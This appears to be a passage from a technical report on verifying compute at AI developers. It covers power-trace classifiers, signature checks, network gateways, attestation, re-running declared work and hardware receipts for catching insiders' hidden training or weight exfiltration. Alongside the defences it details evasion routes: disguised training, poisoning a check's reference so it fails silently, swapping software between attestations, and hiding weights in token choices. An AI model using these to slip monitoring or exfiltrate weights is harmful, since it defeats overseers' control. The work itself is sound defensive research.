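Existing instruments therefore often fail to record the beat. In the 100 MW-scale cluster, the rack power supplies averaged their readings over one second, as the H100 does by default, and the operators logged them only every few seconds. A developer would probably have to install faster meters or reconfigure its existing ones.

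Disguising the work mostly failed in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight methods at 46 settings, and at 43 of those settings the detector caught at least 95% of recordings. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute recordings without reducing throughput. But it made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality, or 81% more after they tuned its settings. They don't know whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

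A long run gives the checker more chances. Kimpson and colleagues compared each five-minute score with 5,000 simulated recordings without a main training job, to find the share p that scored at least as high. They then converted p into a multiplier:

Multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The alarm goes off when the running product of the multipliers exceeds 1,000. A score in the top 1% multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough, while a median score multiplies it by 0.71. In a day of monitoring, this method caught 87% of the 200 best-disguised runs, and nearly all the rest would have escaped however long the checker watched. The method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training job.

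The method is designed to find large training runs, so it is poorly suited to catching insiders. Each small training job in the simulation used 1.25% of the computing power, and the alarm threshold counted these jobs as normal background. The 16 hidden servers in the imagined cluster make up a similar share, 1.28%. A developer's approved training would also produce a beat, which a checker at the building's meter would have to tell apart from the hidden one. Rack meters on servers approved only for inference would be more useful, but the study didn't test them.

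Loads other than training can also trigger the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a GPU's power controller switching back and forth. Three more elaborate detectors each mislabelled at least 97% of every load as training. An alarm therefore shows only that the power draw has a regular cycle like that of training.

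### Checking work against its declaration

A developer may have many approved training jobs, so a checker needs to know whether each job matches its ledger entry. Scher and Thiergart proposed doing this with a signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, so they know what is running while they record the chips' activity. They later compare new activity with those recordings. The two approaches differ in these ways:

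| | Training classifier | Signature check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question it is meant to answer | Is this training? | Is this what was declared? |
| Recordings it learns from | Training, inference and other work | Declared work only |
| Approved training | Raises an alarm | Should raise none if the recordings include it |
| Undeclared non-AI work, such as cryptocurrency mining | Usually raises no alarm | Should raise an alarm |
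| Undeclared training in a new disguise | May miss it if it differs from known examples | Misses it only if it resembles declared work |

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to test a signature check on one H200. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU ran a small language model (168 million parameters), did non-AI work or sat idle. The declared activities were prefill, decode and idling.

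The check used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random until each one is separate from the rest. An unusual recording separates after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson used other recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of their scores exceeded. An alarm went off when three of five consecutive five-second windows, each starting one second after the last, scored above the threshold.

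On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The check caught all 188 that counted, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The median detection delay was three seconds from the first training step. In earlier recordings, the check also caught every window of training that ran as a second program alongside inference, but by a thin margin. The lowest score from the hardest case was 0.658, compared with a threshold of 0.629 that could plausibly have been as high as 0.641 with different calibration data.

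The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the GPU was idle. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, decoded for only 28.5 minutes and did no prefill. The check raised no alarms during decoding, but so short a test can't rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. At the idle rate of one alarm in 8.35 hours, the 14,000 idle GPU-hours a day on the imagined cluster would produce about 1,700 alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but the cluster would probably produce too many to investigate by hand.

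Kimpson compared the check with classifiers similar to Gargiulo and Kulp's. One trained on the same GPU's declared work also detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three alarms in the 28.5 minutes of decoding. Classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings did much worse. One missed the hardest case completely. Another, trained on disguised training, detected that case but labelled all of the honest prefill as training. The comparison is rough because Kimpson did not fully match the original accuracy, but it suggests that training on the GPU's own declared work matters at least as much as the choice of method.

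### Loud and silent failure

A signature check relies on a set of recordings called its reference. Kimpson's check learned from one part of its reference and used the other to set its threshold. When Kimpson deliberately made the reference incomplete, the check failed in two ways. In a loud failure, it raised false alarms on honest work, so the checker knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, it missed hidden training without raising false alarms.

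| Reference | Hidden training episodes | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Caught all 188 | One, while idle | None |
| Only decode in both parts | 164 began while an alarm was already on | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Learned only from decode, but threshold set on decode and idleness | Missed all 188 | None | Silent |

The silent failure comes from how the check sets its threshold, which is the score that 5% of the second set of recordings exceed. Idleness looks very different from decode, so it scores high on a check trained only on decode. Adding idleness to the second set, which can happen without anyone cheating, raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

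Someone could also make the check fail silently by training a model while the checker records the reference. Kimpson's threshold came from 340 five-second windows, or about 28 minutes. When 18 windows (90 seconds) of training were added, they made up 5% of the total, so the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. The check then missed every window of the hardest case.

Including training in the other part of the reference had a similar effect, because the check learned it as normal work. Adding about four minutes of training to just under an hour of honest recordings made the check completely miss a later full fine-tuning run, though it still caught light fine-tuning.

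### Witnessed recordings and known test cases

A reference recording is trustworthy only if a witness can confirm that nothing undeclared ran while it was being made. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors check each item against a template and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. On a company's cluster, the administrators who would normally set up the recording are also the people most able to add hidden work. Someone else should therefore start the job, using files whose hashes match the ledger entry, and that person needs some assurance that nothing else is running on the server.

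The witness should record over several days, because a check using a short reference from one session flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of decode from the rest of that session. The recordings have to include every kind of declared work, and the witness should leave some recordings out of the reference to test for false alarms.

The checker can reveal a silent failure with positive controls, which means running jobs known to be training and seeing whether the check flags them. The check in the table with the faulty threshold flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one test would have exposed it. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hardest case. The controls therefore need to include cases that look very similar to declared work, such as a small training job alongside approved inference.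 Administrators probably shouldn't know when the tests will happen.

Even a well-tested check might miss the kind of job an insider is most likely to run. Kimpson's recordings didn't include the mixed form of light fine-tuning that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, and none of the disguises were designed to evade this check. Kimpson also tested only one model on one GPU. A developer serving many models would need far more recordings, and it isn't known how well the check would work across those models.

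The approach seems best suited to services that rarely change. Copos and Peisert noted that 10 to 50 programs often account for 60–80% of the work on a scientific computer, which makes a library of signatures practical. Researchers at an AI developer may change their code every day, and each change could require a new recording. A chatbot service that runs the same model on 2,000 GPUs for months would be much easier to cover.

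The hidden AI jobs in Kimpson's study were all training runs. An insider with exclusive access might instead run private inference on a service's GPUs, using a version of the approved model without its guardrails. If the two versions have the same size and structure, their power patterns might be nearly identical. A checker could test this by running both versions on the same server, but none of these studies did.

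## Network traffic, attestation and re-running declared work

When power patterns can't distinguish an approved model from a copy without its guardrails, a checker needs evidence about the data transferred, the software the machines loaded or the model's answers. Network records, attestation and re-execution can provide some of it.

### Traffic that large training runs can't avoid

At every training step, servers exchange corrections that contain one number for each weight. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, these take up 140 GB. If each server holds a full copy of the model, it has to send at least that much at every step. With ten-second steps, the 16 unexplained servers on the hypothetical cluster would together send at least 224 GB a second for as long as the job ran.

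Streaming text to users creates far less network traffic than training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token it streams. By the earlier estimate, the same 16 servers could produce about 4 billion tokens a day from a model of this size. With formatting, that is about 9 MB a second, roughly 1/24,000 of the traffic from training.

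A fine-tuning job that fits on one server sends its corrections over the links between that server's GPUs, so none of them reach the cluster's network. Loading a 140 GB starting model from shared storage would cause a short burst of traffic, which would look odd on a server that should be idle. If the model is already on the server's own disk, there is no burst. A quiet network is therefore good evidence against a large hidden training run but weak evidence against a small one.

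### Hosts, switches and taps

A checker can measure traffic in three places:

| Where | What it records | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | Addresses, amount of data and times for each connection | May miss traffic that bypasses the operating system |
| Switch | Data through each port, often with details of a sample of packets | Small flows can fall outside the sample |
| Passive tap | A full copy of the signal on one cable | Covers only the cables that have taps |

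*Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) describes Workfeed, a host-based system. Small programs in the operating system's kernel record each completed connection, and one machine in each rack collects the results. Workfeed barely slows the servers, but it covers only connections that use TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery. It would miss most training traffic, because large AI clusters usually move data between GPUs by remote direct memory access, in which network cards read and write memory without the operating system handling each packet. Workfeed also runs on the machine that the administrator controls.

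A network switch counts the data passing through it regardless of what software the servers run. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) combines switch records with logs from a customised version of NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between GPUs, to map each job to its servers, GPUs, network cards and switches. The framework is meant for troubleshooting, but a checker could compare its map with the job ledger. If the ledger assigns eight servers to a job and a ninth is exchanging data with them, either the ledger is out of date or the ninth server is doing undeclared work. The NCCL logs come from the servers being checked, so the checker should rely on the switch records where the two disagree.

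A passive tap splits the light in an optical fibre and sends part of it to a separate recorder. The splitter has no software to reconfigure. Storing everything would be impractical, since the 16 servers in the training example would produce over 19 petabytes a day. A recorder could instead keep only the amounts, times and hashes. The next step would be to use the data between GPUs to verify that a cluster ran only the claimed job, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

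Cluster operators routinely use host and switch records. Passive taps are also an established technology, but there doesn't seem to be a public example of a developer using them to check its own GPUs against approved jobs.

### Dividing a cluster into islands

An operator can also limit what GPUs can do by putting very slow network links between groups of them, as in Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip example. They consider this promising and expect it to need physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to anyone's code.

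Suppose each group of 128 GPUs on the imagined cluster can exchange only 100 megabits a second with the outside. The tokens from 16 servers running inference would fit within that limit, since they need about 74 megabits a second. One set of corrections for the 70-billion-parameter model would take just over three hours to cross the same link, so a joint run of 10,000 steps would spend about three and a half years on communication.

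The limit becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication, such as by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them. Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. If a new method needed a hundredth of the data, the 10,000 steps would need only 13 days of communication. An operator would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and eventually the limit would slow legitimate inference.

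Fixed groups of servers limit the size of a job that insiders can hide, but insiders could still hide smaller ones. Researchers also need to combine servers differently from week to week, so fixed groups would suit servers that only run inference.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more adaptable restriction. Traffic leaving each GPU would be encrypted, and a job would have to declare which GPUs need to exchange data. A separate system would approve the list and provide the keys, so a GPU outside the list couldn't read the traffic. The approvals would also record every group of GPUs that worked together. This needs hardware that nobody has deployed yet.

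### What leaves the building

Traffic leaving the building can show where a job's results went, which a power meter can't. In the ROME case, outbound traffic triggered the firewall's alerts. A checker could also compare the traffic's content with the declared work.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would make this comparison possible between an operator and an outside checker who don't trust each other:

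1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that someone could use to carry a hidden message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
3. It computes hashes of the content and gives the checker only the hashes. A passive splitter lets the operator confirm that nothing else reaches the checker.
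4. The operator stores the content. The checker later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to test against the declared work.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the checker tests k of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 tests give the checker a 96% chance of noticing, however much traffic there is. This works well against an operator who misreports on a large scale. But if an insider's traffic accounted for one record in a million, the same number of tests would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding it. A checker looking for insiders would do better to start with unusual destinations and volumes.

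The data centre's boundary is a useful place to look for private inference, because an insider in an office has to get the answers out. But a secretly fine-tuned model may never cross it. Cankaya and colleagues say the gateway is meant to stop hidden results from leaving and doesn't directly prevent hidden computing inside.

Results could also leave inside approved answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, and someone who controls the software can use those choices to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an attacker could still hide about 0.1 bits per token even if a checker re-ran the answers. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a 1 TB model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the imagined chatbot service on 2,000 GPUs would need about 230 days to leak the model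 but only half an hour to leak a 100 MB file, which could hold the results of a light fine-tuning job. These are worst cases, in which the attacker controls every answer.

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and they point out that financial and military networks already use its main components.

### From start-up to a signed report

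Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the H100 onwards support attestation as part of confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected environment that the host's own software can't read or alter. The process works roughly like this:

1. Nvidia gives each GPU a unique private key during manufacture and issues a certificate that links the key to that GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature and computes hashes of it, known as measurements.
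3. A checker sends a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the number and the measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The checker's software traces the signature back to Nvidia, confirms that Nvidia hasn't withdrawn the certificate and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. Nvidia publishes these values for its firmware and drivers, and an organisation could accept a shorter list.

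Each GPU's unique key lets a checker tell apart two GPUs of the same model, which timing puzzles can't do. On the imagined cluster, the checker could challenge all 10,000 GPUs and match the replies to the serial numbers in the purchase records.

The GPU's report identifies the firmware and driver but not the model or the training program. Attesting the server's CPU can fill part of this gap. Petrie and Aarne describe systems in development at the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loaded. They also sign a temporary key, which signs the code and data that arrive later. An auditor who receives complete logs can check them against the signatures.

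Attestation could help guard against secret loyalties. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to confirm that a model has the same weights and code in deployment as in testing. If someone fine-tuned the model after its safety tests, the hash of the weights would change.

Attestation leaves two large gaps. The first is that a machine that never sends a report leaves no evidence of what it ran. Petrie and Aarne note that attestation makes records harder to fake but doesn't stop a developer from running other software without it. The second is that software can change between reports. An administrator of the imagined cluster could let a server report at nine o'clock, restart it with different software and restore the approved version before the next check. The checker should therefore send challenges at unpredictable times, require a new report after every restart and count the hours of any GPU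 that doesn't report as unexplained.

Approved software can also do unapproved work. The same training program can train any model on any data, and the same inference program can process private requests as well as customers' requests. Adding hashes of the weights and data to the report would expose a switch to a different model, but not a research director's use of the approved model for an unapproved purpose.

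Confidential computing is also weaker against people with physical access to the machines. In 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers have since broken similar protections on server processors by attaching hardware to the memory.

Some of this is in commercial use, but support for large jobs has lagged. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support jobs that used several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

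### Re-running a sample of the work

Re-execution tests whether the declared computation took place, which neither a hash in the ledger nor attestation can show.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure for testing training runs. The person running the job divides it into segments of a fixed number of steps and saves the weights at the end of each segment. At the end of each pass through the data, they combine hashes of the saved weights into a single hash and publish it. A random number generated after publication then determines which segments to test, so they can't prepare those segments specially. They can delete the rest to save space.

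The checker loads the weights from the start of a chosen segment, repeats the steps with the same data and compares the result:

Mismatch = distance between the re-run's final weights and the saved final weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

The mismatch is close to zero for an honestly reported segment, and larger if someone tampered with the corrections, used different data or never did the computation.

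The checker can also time the re-run to estimate how many GPU-hours the declared work should have taken. The imagined job described earlier held 1,024 GPUs for ten days, or 245,760 GPU-hours, so re-running 1% of it on the same kind of servers should take about 2,460 GPU-hours. If the re-run took only 1,670, the team would have to account for about 79,000 of the job's GPU-hours. Metering the same re-run would show how much energy the work needs, the measurement that lowered the worst-case limit on hidden computing from 1.16 to 0.34.

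Re-running a job without checking its timing confirms the declared work but can't reveal a second job that ran beside it. Re-running also repeats any bad instructions in the job. If, before the run starts, someone adds examples to the approved dataset that teach the model a secret loyalty, the re-run will match, and only a person or program that inspects the data could find the problem.

To re-run each other's work, rival states need a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A company can re-run work on its own GPUs, as long as the people under suspicion don't operate them.

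### Why honest re-runs rarely match exactly

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they add billions of numbers, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling at once.

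*Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who repeats GPU work on an ordinary processor, and explains that the results may not match bit for bit even when the original work was correct. In text, the differences can grow quickly because one changed token affects everything after it. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a test that ran the same prompt through the same model 1,000 times, always picking the most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers.

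An organisation can remove much of this variation by re-running work on the same type of GPU with software that keeps the order of operations fixed. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software for a large production model, with supposedly little loss of speed. Matching the GPU type is less practical where a service runs on several types, so the checker then needs to allow for some variation.

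### Checking answers from a model

Karvonen and colleagues narrow the tolerance by sharing the random numbers that the service used. To pick a token, most inference software calculates this for every candidate and takes the highest:

Total = model's score + temperature × random number

A model chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value, or seed, and its temperature setting controls how much the answers vary. If the checker has the seed, only rounding errors can make its tokens differ from an honest service's. The checker can also feed in the finished text and check every position at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer one token at a time.

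In tests, over 98% of tokens matched. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish an approved model from a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the service and the checker used different GPUs. For one model, a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences.

The tests didn't include a copy of the approved model with its guardrails removed. Such a copy should stand out when it answers a request that the approved model would refuse, though perhaps less on ordinary questions. An insider wouldn't submit those answers for checking, so the sample has to come from a record the insider doesn't control, such as the hashes at the building's boundary.

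Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, re-ran honest answers from four models. Only 0.4–1.75% of tokens differed, but 41–87% of the answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm triggered by any mismatch would be useless.

Most honest mismatches occur where the two best candidates were nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore look for mismatches where the gap was wide, and combine the evidence from many answers. The score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by:

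Factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is the upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. If q is 10% and λ is at its maximum of 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. When 10% of honest answers look suspicious, the average factor is 1, so honest work doesn't make the score grow on average. The full method uses seven scores to cover different sizes of gap and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, provided the questions, model and software resemble those used to estimate q.

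They used this to look for stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. It caught the less informed attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms in the simulated honest streams. An attacker who knew the seed escaped detection in several tests by leaking data very slowly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) runs the checks on a separate, isolated server so that they don't slow the live service. For one model, it estimates that the checks would extend the time to leak 1 TB from about a day to more than 200 days.

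This is currently the most usable form of re-execution. Karvonen and colleagues have published an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. An operator would still have to keep the prompts, answers and seeds, which creates a privacy problem for a service with outside customers.

### Checking a training run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a system that records every training update. Each entry contains short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, a fingerprint of the optimiser's internal state and hashes of the data. The entries form a chain, so changing one breaks the links after it. The system repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they followed the declared method.

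If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of n false updates is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 63% for 100 false updates and 95% for 300. The hypothetical fine-tuning job described earlier, on 100,000 documents, would need 1,000 updates in batches of 100. If someone hid those updates in an approved run, the checks would almost certainly catch at least one.

A more careful insider would fine-tune a copy of the model elsewhere. But the system also checks that the final model appears in the chain, so it would catch a last round of fine-tuning that is missing from the ledger, provided that someone compares the deployed model with the chain.

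In the experiments, the system detected swapped, added and removed training data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found could poison a model. An earlier method, which looks for statistical traces of the data in the trained model, was much less reliable at detecting additions. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model in ways the fingerprints wouldn't reveal, but every altered model they report failed the check.

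The largest test used a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, and the recording made training take up to 1.19 times as long. At that rate, the ten-day job on 1,024 GPUs would need almost two more days, or about 47,000 extra GPU-hours, although the slowdown at that scale is unknown. The practical version also relies on the engineering assumption that the person training the model can't copy or alter a disguised program, which would need testing against an administrator with host access.

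Cryptographic proofs could let checkers verify declared work without re-running it, which would also avoid the matching problem. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer from a given input, and others that each training update used the declared weights and data. The checker can confirm these claims without seeing the weights. But producing the proofs takes far too long. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs 803 seconds to prove a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, plus another 23 days for a preparatory step. A company that can show its checkers the weights has little reason to accept that delay.

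### Receipts that count operations

Power meters leave a wide range of possible operation counts, and re-execution covers only a sample of the declared work. Petrie and colleagues propose adding hardware that would count operations directly, an approach they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it could observe the data going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key the processor uses to sign its statements.

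Petrie and Aarne sketch how these processors could produce a receipt for a job that uses many GPUs. Each GPU starts with its memory cleared, a new identification number and an operation count of zero. When it sends data to another GPU, it attaches a list of every GPU whose work contributed to that data and how many operations each had done. The receiving GPU adds any new entries to its own list and, if a GPU is already on it, keeps the higher count.

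In this small imagined example, GPU A does 300 operations and GPU B does 200:

| Event | List held by A | List held by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A does 300 operations | A: 300 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 300 | A: 300, B: 0 |
| B does 200 operations | A: 300 | A: 300, B: 200 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 300, B: 200 | A: 300, B: 200 |

The correct total is 500. If the GPUs passed on a single running total, B would return 500 and A would add its own 300 again, making 800. Keeping separate entries prevents this double counting and takes little space. A list covering a million sources would need about 30 MB, and one for the imagined cluster about 0.3 MB. When the final result leaves the cluster, the list goes with it in a signed certificate.

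Someone could try to lower the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new job as if it were ordinary data. The receipt would therefore include a hash of any outside data, and an auditor would have to explain where the data came from. Alternatively, the hardware could accept only data whose hash had existed for several months. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the limit is 10²⁶ operations per run and the delay is three months, so reaching 10²⁷ by chaining runs together would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

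A delay like that would do little against an insider, who can start from a finished model and needs only a few GPU-hours. The receipt itself would be more useful, because a company could refuse to deploy any model whose receipt didn't match a ledger entry. A secret round of fine-tuning would appear as extra operations on GPUs that the entry didn't list. A checker would also need to compare each GPU's full count with the receipts for approved work, because the receipts may leave out work that never contributed to any message or result. That comparison would require the hardware to save the count before every restart.

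The count would be only as accurate as its source. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking it from the GPU's performance counters, the programs sent to the GPU, or the GPU's power draw. Performance counters and power draw both have weaknesses as sources, as earlier measurements showed.

Nobody has built the whole system. A prototype existed in April 2025, but it worked by measuring power at high resolution. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card is the most promising way to add the hardware to existing servers, and they outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that if manufacturers built it into new chips instead, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

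## Which insiders could falsify which records

Until new hardware can issue receipts, a checker must compare records from equipment that the organisation's own staff install and run. An insider who controls a record can make it match a false account, so the checker needs to know who controls each one.

### Who controls what

The tables below show which of seven records people in each of seven jobs at an AI developer could falsify. There doesn't seem to be a published account of who holds which logins at these companies, so the entries are inferences from what each job normally involves. They also assume that each team has administrative access only to its own equipment, though many real clusters don't divide access so cleanly.

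"Can" means the person could falsify the record alone. "With a helper" means the person has part of the access needed, or can give orders to someone who has it. "Cannot" means the person's job gives them no part of that access and no authority over anyone who has it. Far more people could stop a record than falsify it, but stopping it leaves a gap, and the checker counts the missing hours as unexplained.

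| Role | Job ledger | GPU counters | Management controller | Attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher who submits jobs | Can, for the purpose: writes the request | Cannot: no host access | Cannot: no login | Cannot: no host access |
| System administrator | Can, for servers and times: runs the scheduler | Can: controls the driver | Can: usually holds the login | Cannot: the chip signs the report |
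| Hypervisor or firmware engineer | Cannot: no login | Can: controls the layers under the driver | Can: maintains its firmware | With a helper: someone else approves the software |
| Network engineer | Cannot: no login | Can, if readings travel unsigned | Can, if readings travel unsigned | Cannot: the chip signs the report |
| Facilities engineer | Cannot: no login | Cannot: no host access | Cannot: no login | With a helper: has only physical access |
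| Ledger administrator | Can: edits entries | Cannot: no host access | Cannot: no login | With a helper: may keep the approved hashes |
| Executive who approves jobs | Can: approves false entries | With a helper: gives orders to administrators | With a helper: gives orders to administrators | With a helper: can order a change to the approved list |

The other three records come from equipment outside the servers:

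| Role | Rack meter | Building meter | Network record from the switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher who submits jobs | Cannot: no login | Cannot: no login | Cannot: no login |
| System administrator | Cannot: facilities team holds the login | Cannot: facilities team holds the login | Cannot: network team holds the login |
| Hypervisor or firmware engineer | Cannot: separate device | Cannot: separate device | Cannot: the switch does its own counting |
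| Network engineer | Can, if readings travel unsigned | With a helper: the utility keeps its own reading | Can: runs the switches |
| Facilities engineer | Can: installs and calibrates it | With a helper: the utility keeps its own reading | Cannot: no login |
| Ledger administrator | Cannot: no login | Cannot: no login | Cannot: no login |
| Executive who approves jobs | With a helper: gives orders to facilities staff | With helpers: needs facilities staff and the utility | With a helper: gives orders to network staff |

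Comparing the GPU counters with the management controllers provides little protection against the system administrator, who controls both.

The network engineer could falsify more records than the job title suggests, because other teams' readings travel over the network on their way to a database. If each instrument signed its readings, the engineer could no longer falsify most of these records, but would still control the switch records.

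Attestation is the hardest record for most staff to falsify, because the chip signs the report itself. The facilities engineer's entry reflects attestation's weakness against physical tampering. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft security standard for AI developers, that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the server's ordinary processor. A weakness there could therefore affect the GPU's protection too.

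The building meter is also hard to falsify because an outside company keeps its own reading. But it reveals the least, since the 16 hidden training servers in the earlier example raised its reading by only 1%.

### When two records count as one

Two records are independent only if no single person or system controls both. Instruments that look separate may share a login, a database or a source of software updates. Thiergart and colleagues apply similar reasoning to suppliers. Their draft requires network links between protected sites to have two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so one supplier's mistake shouldn't expose the link.

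Suppose the ledger for the imagined cluster lists 16 servers as under repair for a week, but an administrator is using each of them for a separate fine-tuning job. The checker collects five records, and all of them fit the repair story:

| Record | Who can change it | Where the readings are stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair list in the ledger | System administrator | Monitoring database |
| GPU counters | System administrator | Monitoring database |
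| Management controllers | System administrator | Monitoring database |
| Rack meters | System administrator, who set up their logging | Monitoring database |
| Switch records | Network engineer | Network team's own server |

The facilities team installed the rack meters, but here the administrator connected them to the monitoring system and can edit the results. Four of the five records therefore share an administrator, so the five provide only two independent checks.

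Suppose each person who controls a record has a 10% chance of being dishonest. If five unconnected people each controlled one of the five records, the chance that all were dishonest would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If two unconnected people controlled all five, the chance would be 0.1², or 1 in 100, which is a thousand times higher. The 10% is invented, and real wrongdoers may seek out jobs with more access, but the example shows how much counting records instead of the people who control them can overstate the protection.

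Nobody falsified the switch records in this example, but they don't help, because each job fits on one server and sends almost nothing across the cluster's network. The checker has five matching records but no good evidence that the servers were idle.

The cheapest remedy is to send the rack-meter readings to a database that only the facilities team can edit. The readings would then show the extra power each hidden job uses. This would require a separate login and a small server, but no new meters. If the organisation instead moved the switch records into the monitoring database for convenience, all five records would count as one.

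### Protecting the chip or metering it from outside

Much of the research on verification assumes that the operator is hostile and controls the whole site. Researchers disagree about which readings could still be trusted in that case. Some would protect the readings inside the chip with tamper-resistant hardware, while others would put instruments outside the operator's control.

The main advantage of on-chip readings is detail. Baker and colleagues point out that on-chip features can give direct information about a chip's code and data, while outside instruments have to infer what the chip is doing. GPUs already have basic counters, but they lack protection against tampering.

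*BARE-AI* (2026), a design for detecting attacks that flip bits in a model's weights, suggests that protection could be cheap. Its monitor needs only a few kilobytes of memory inside the chip, far less than the weights take up, and designers can harden that memory at low cost. Only trusted firmware can write the monitor's settings, so an ordinary user or someone inside a virtual machine can't lower its alarm thresholds.

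Whoever controls the trusted firmware controls the monitor. Monfared and colleagues note that GPU firmware is vendor-signed and closed-source. With a protected monitor, the developer's own staff would therefore have little power over its readings, and the developer would have to trust the chip company. A developer that designs its own chips might also sign its own firmware, in which case its firmware engineers could still falsify the readings.

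This approach would mostly require development time and money to replace GPUs. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware it needs don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to influence a chip's design early. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At $30,000 each, new GPUs for the imagined cluster would cost $300 million.

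The chips might also be insecure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies in 2024. They argue that this is partly because the same chip has to do the work and check it, and because stronger security can mean a slower chip or a later release. Monfared and colleagues say that even confidential computing on both the server and the GPU provides no guaranteed account of how much computing took place.

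Outside instruments avoid this because their readings don't pass through any silicon or software the operator controls, as Kimpson and colleagues put it. An organisation can add these instruments to GPUs it already owns and choose a simple design from a supplier it trusts. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that evading an outside probe requires substantial changes to the workload.

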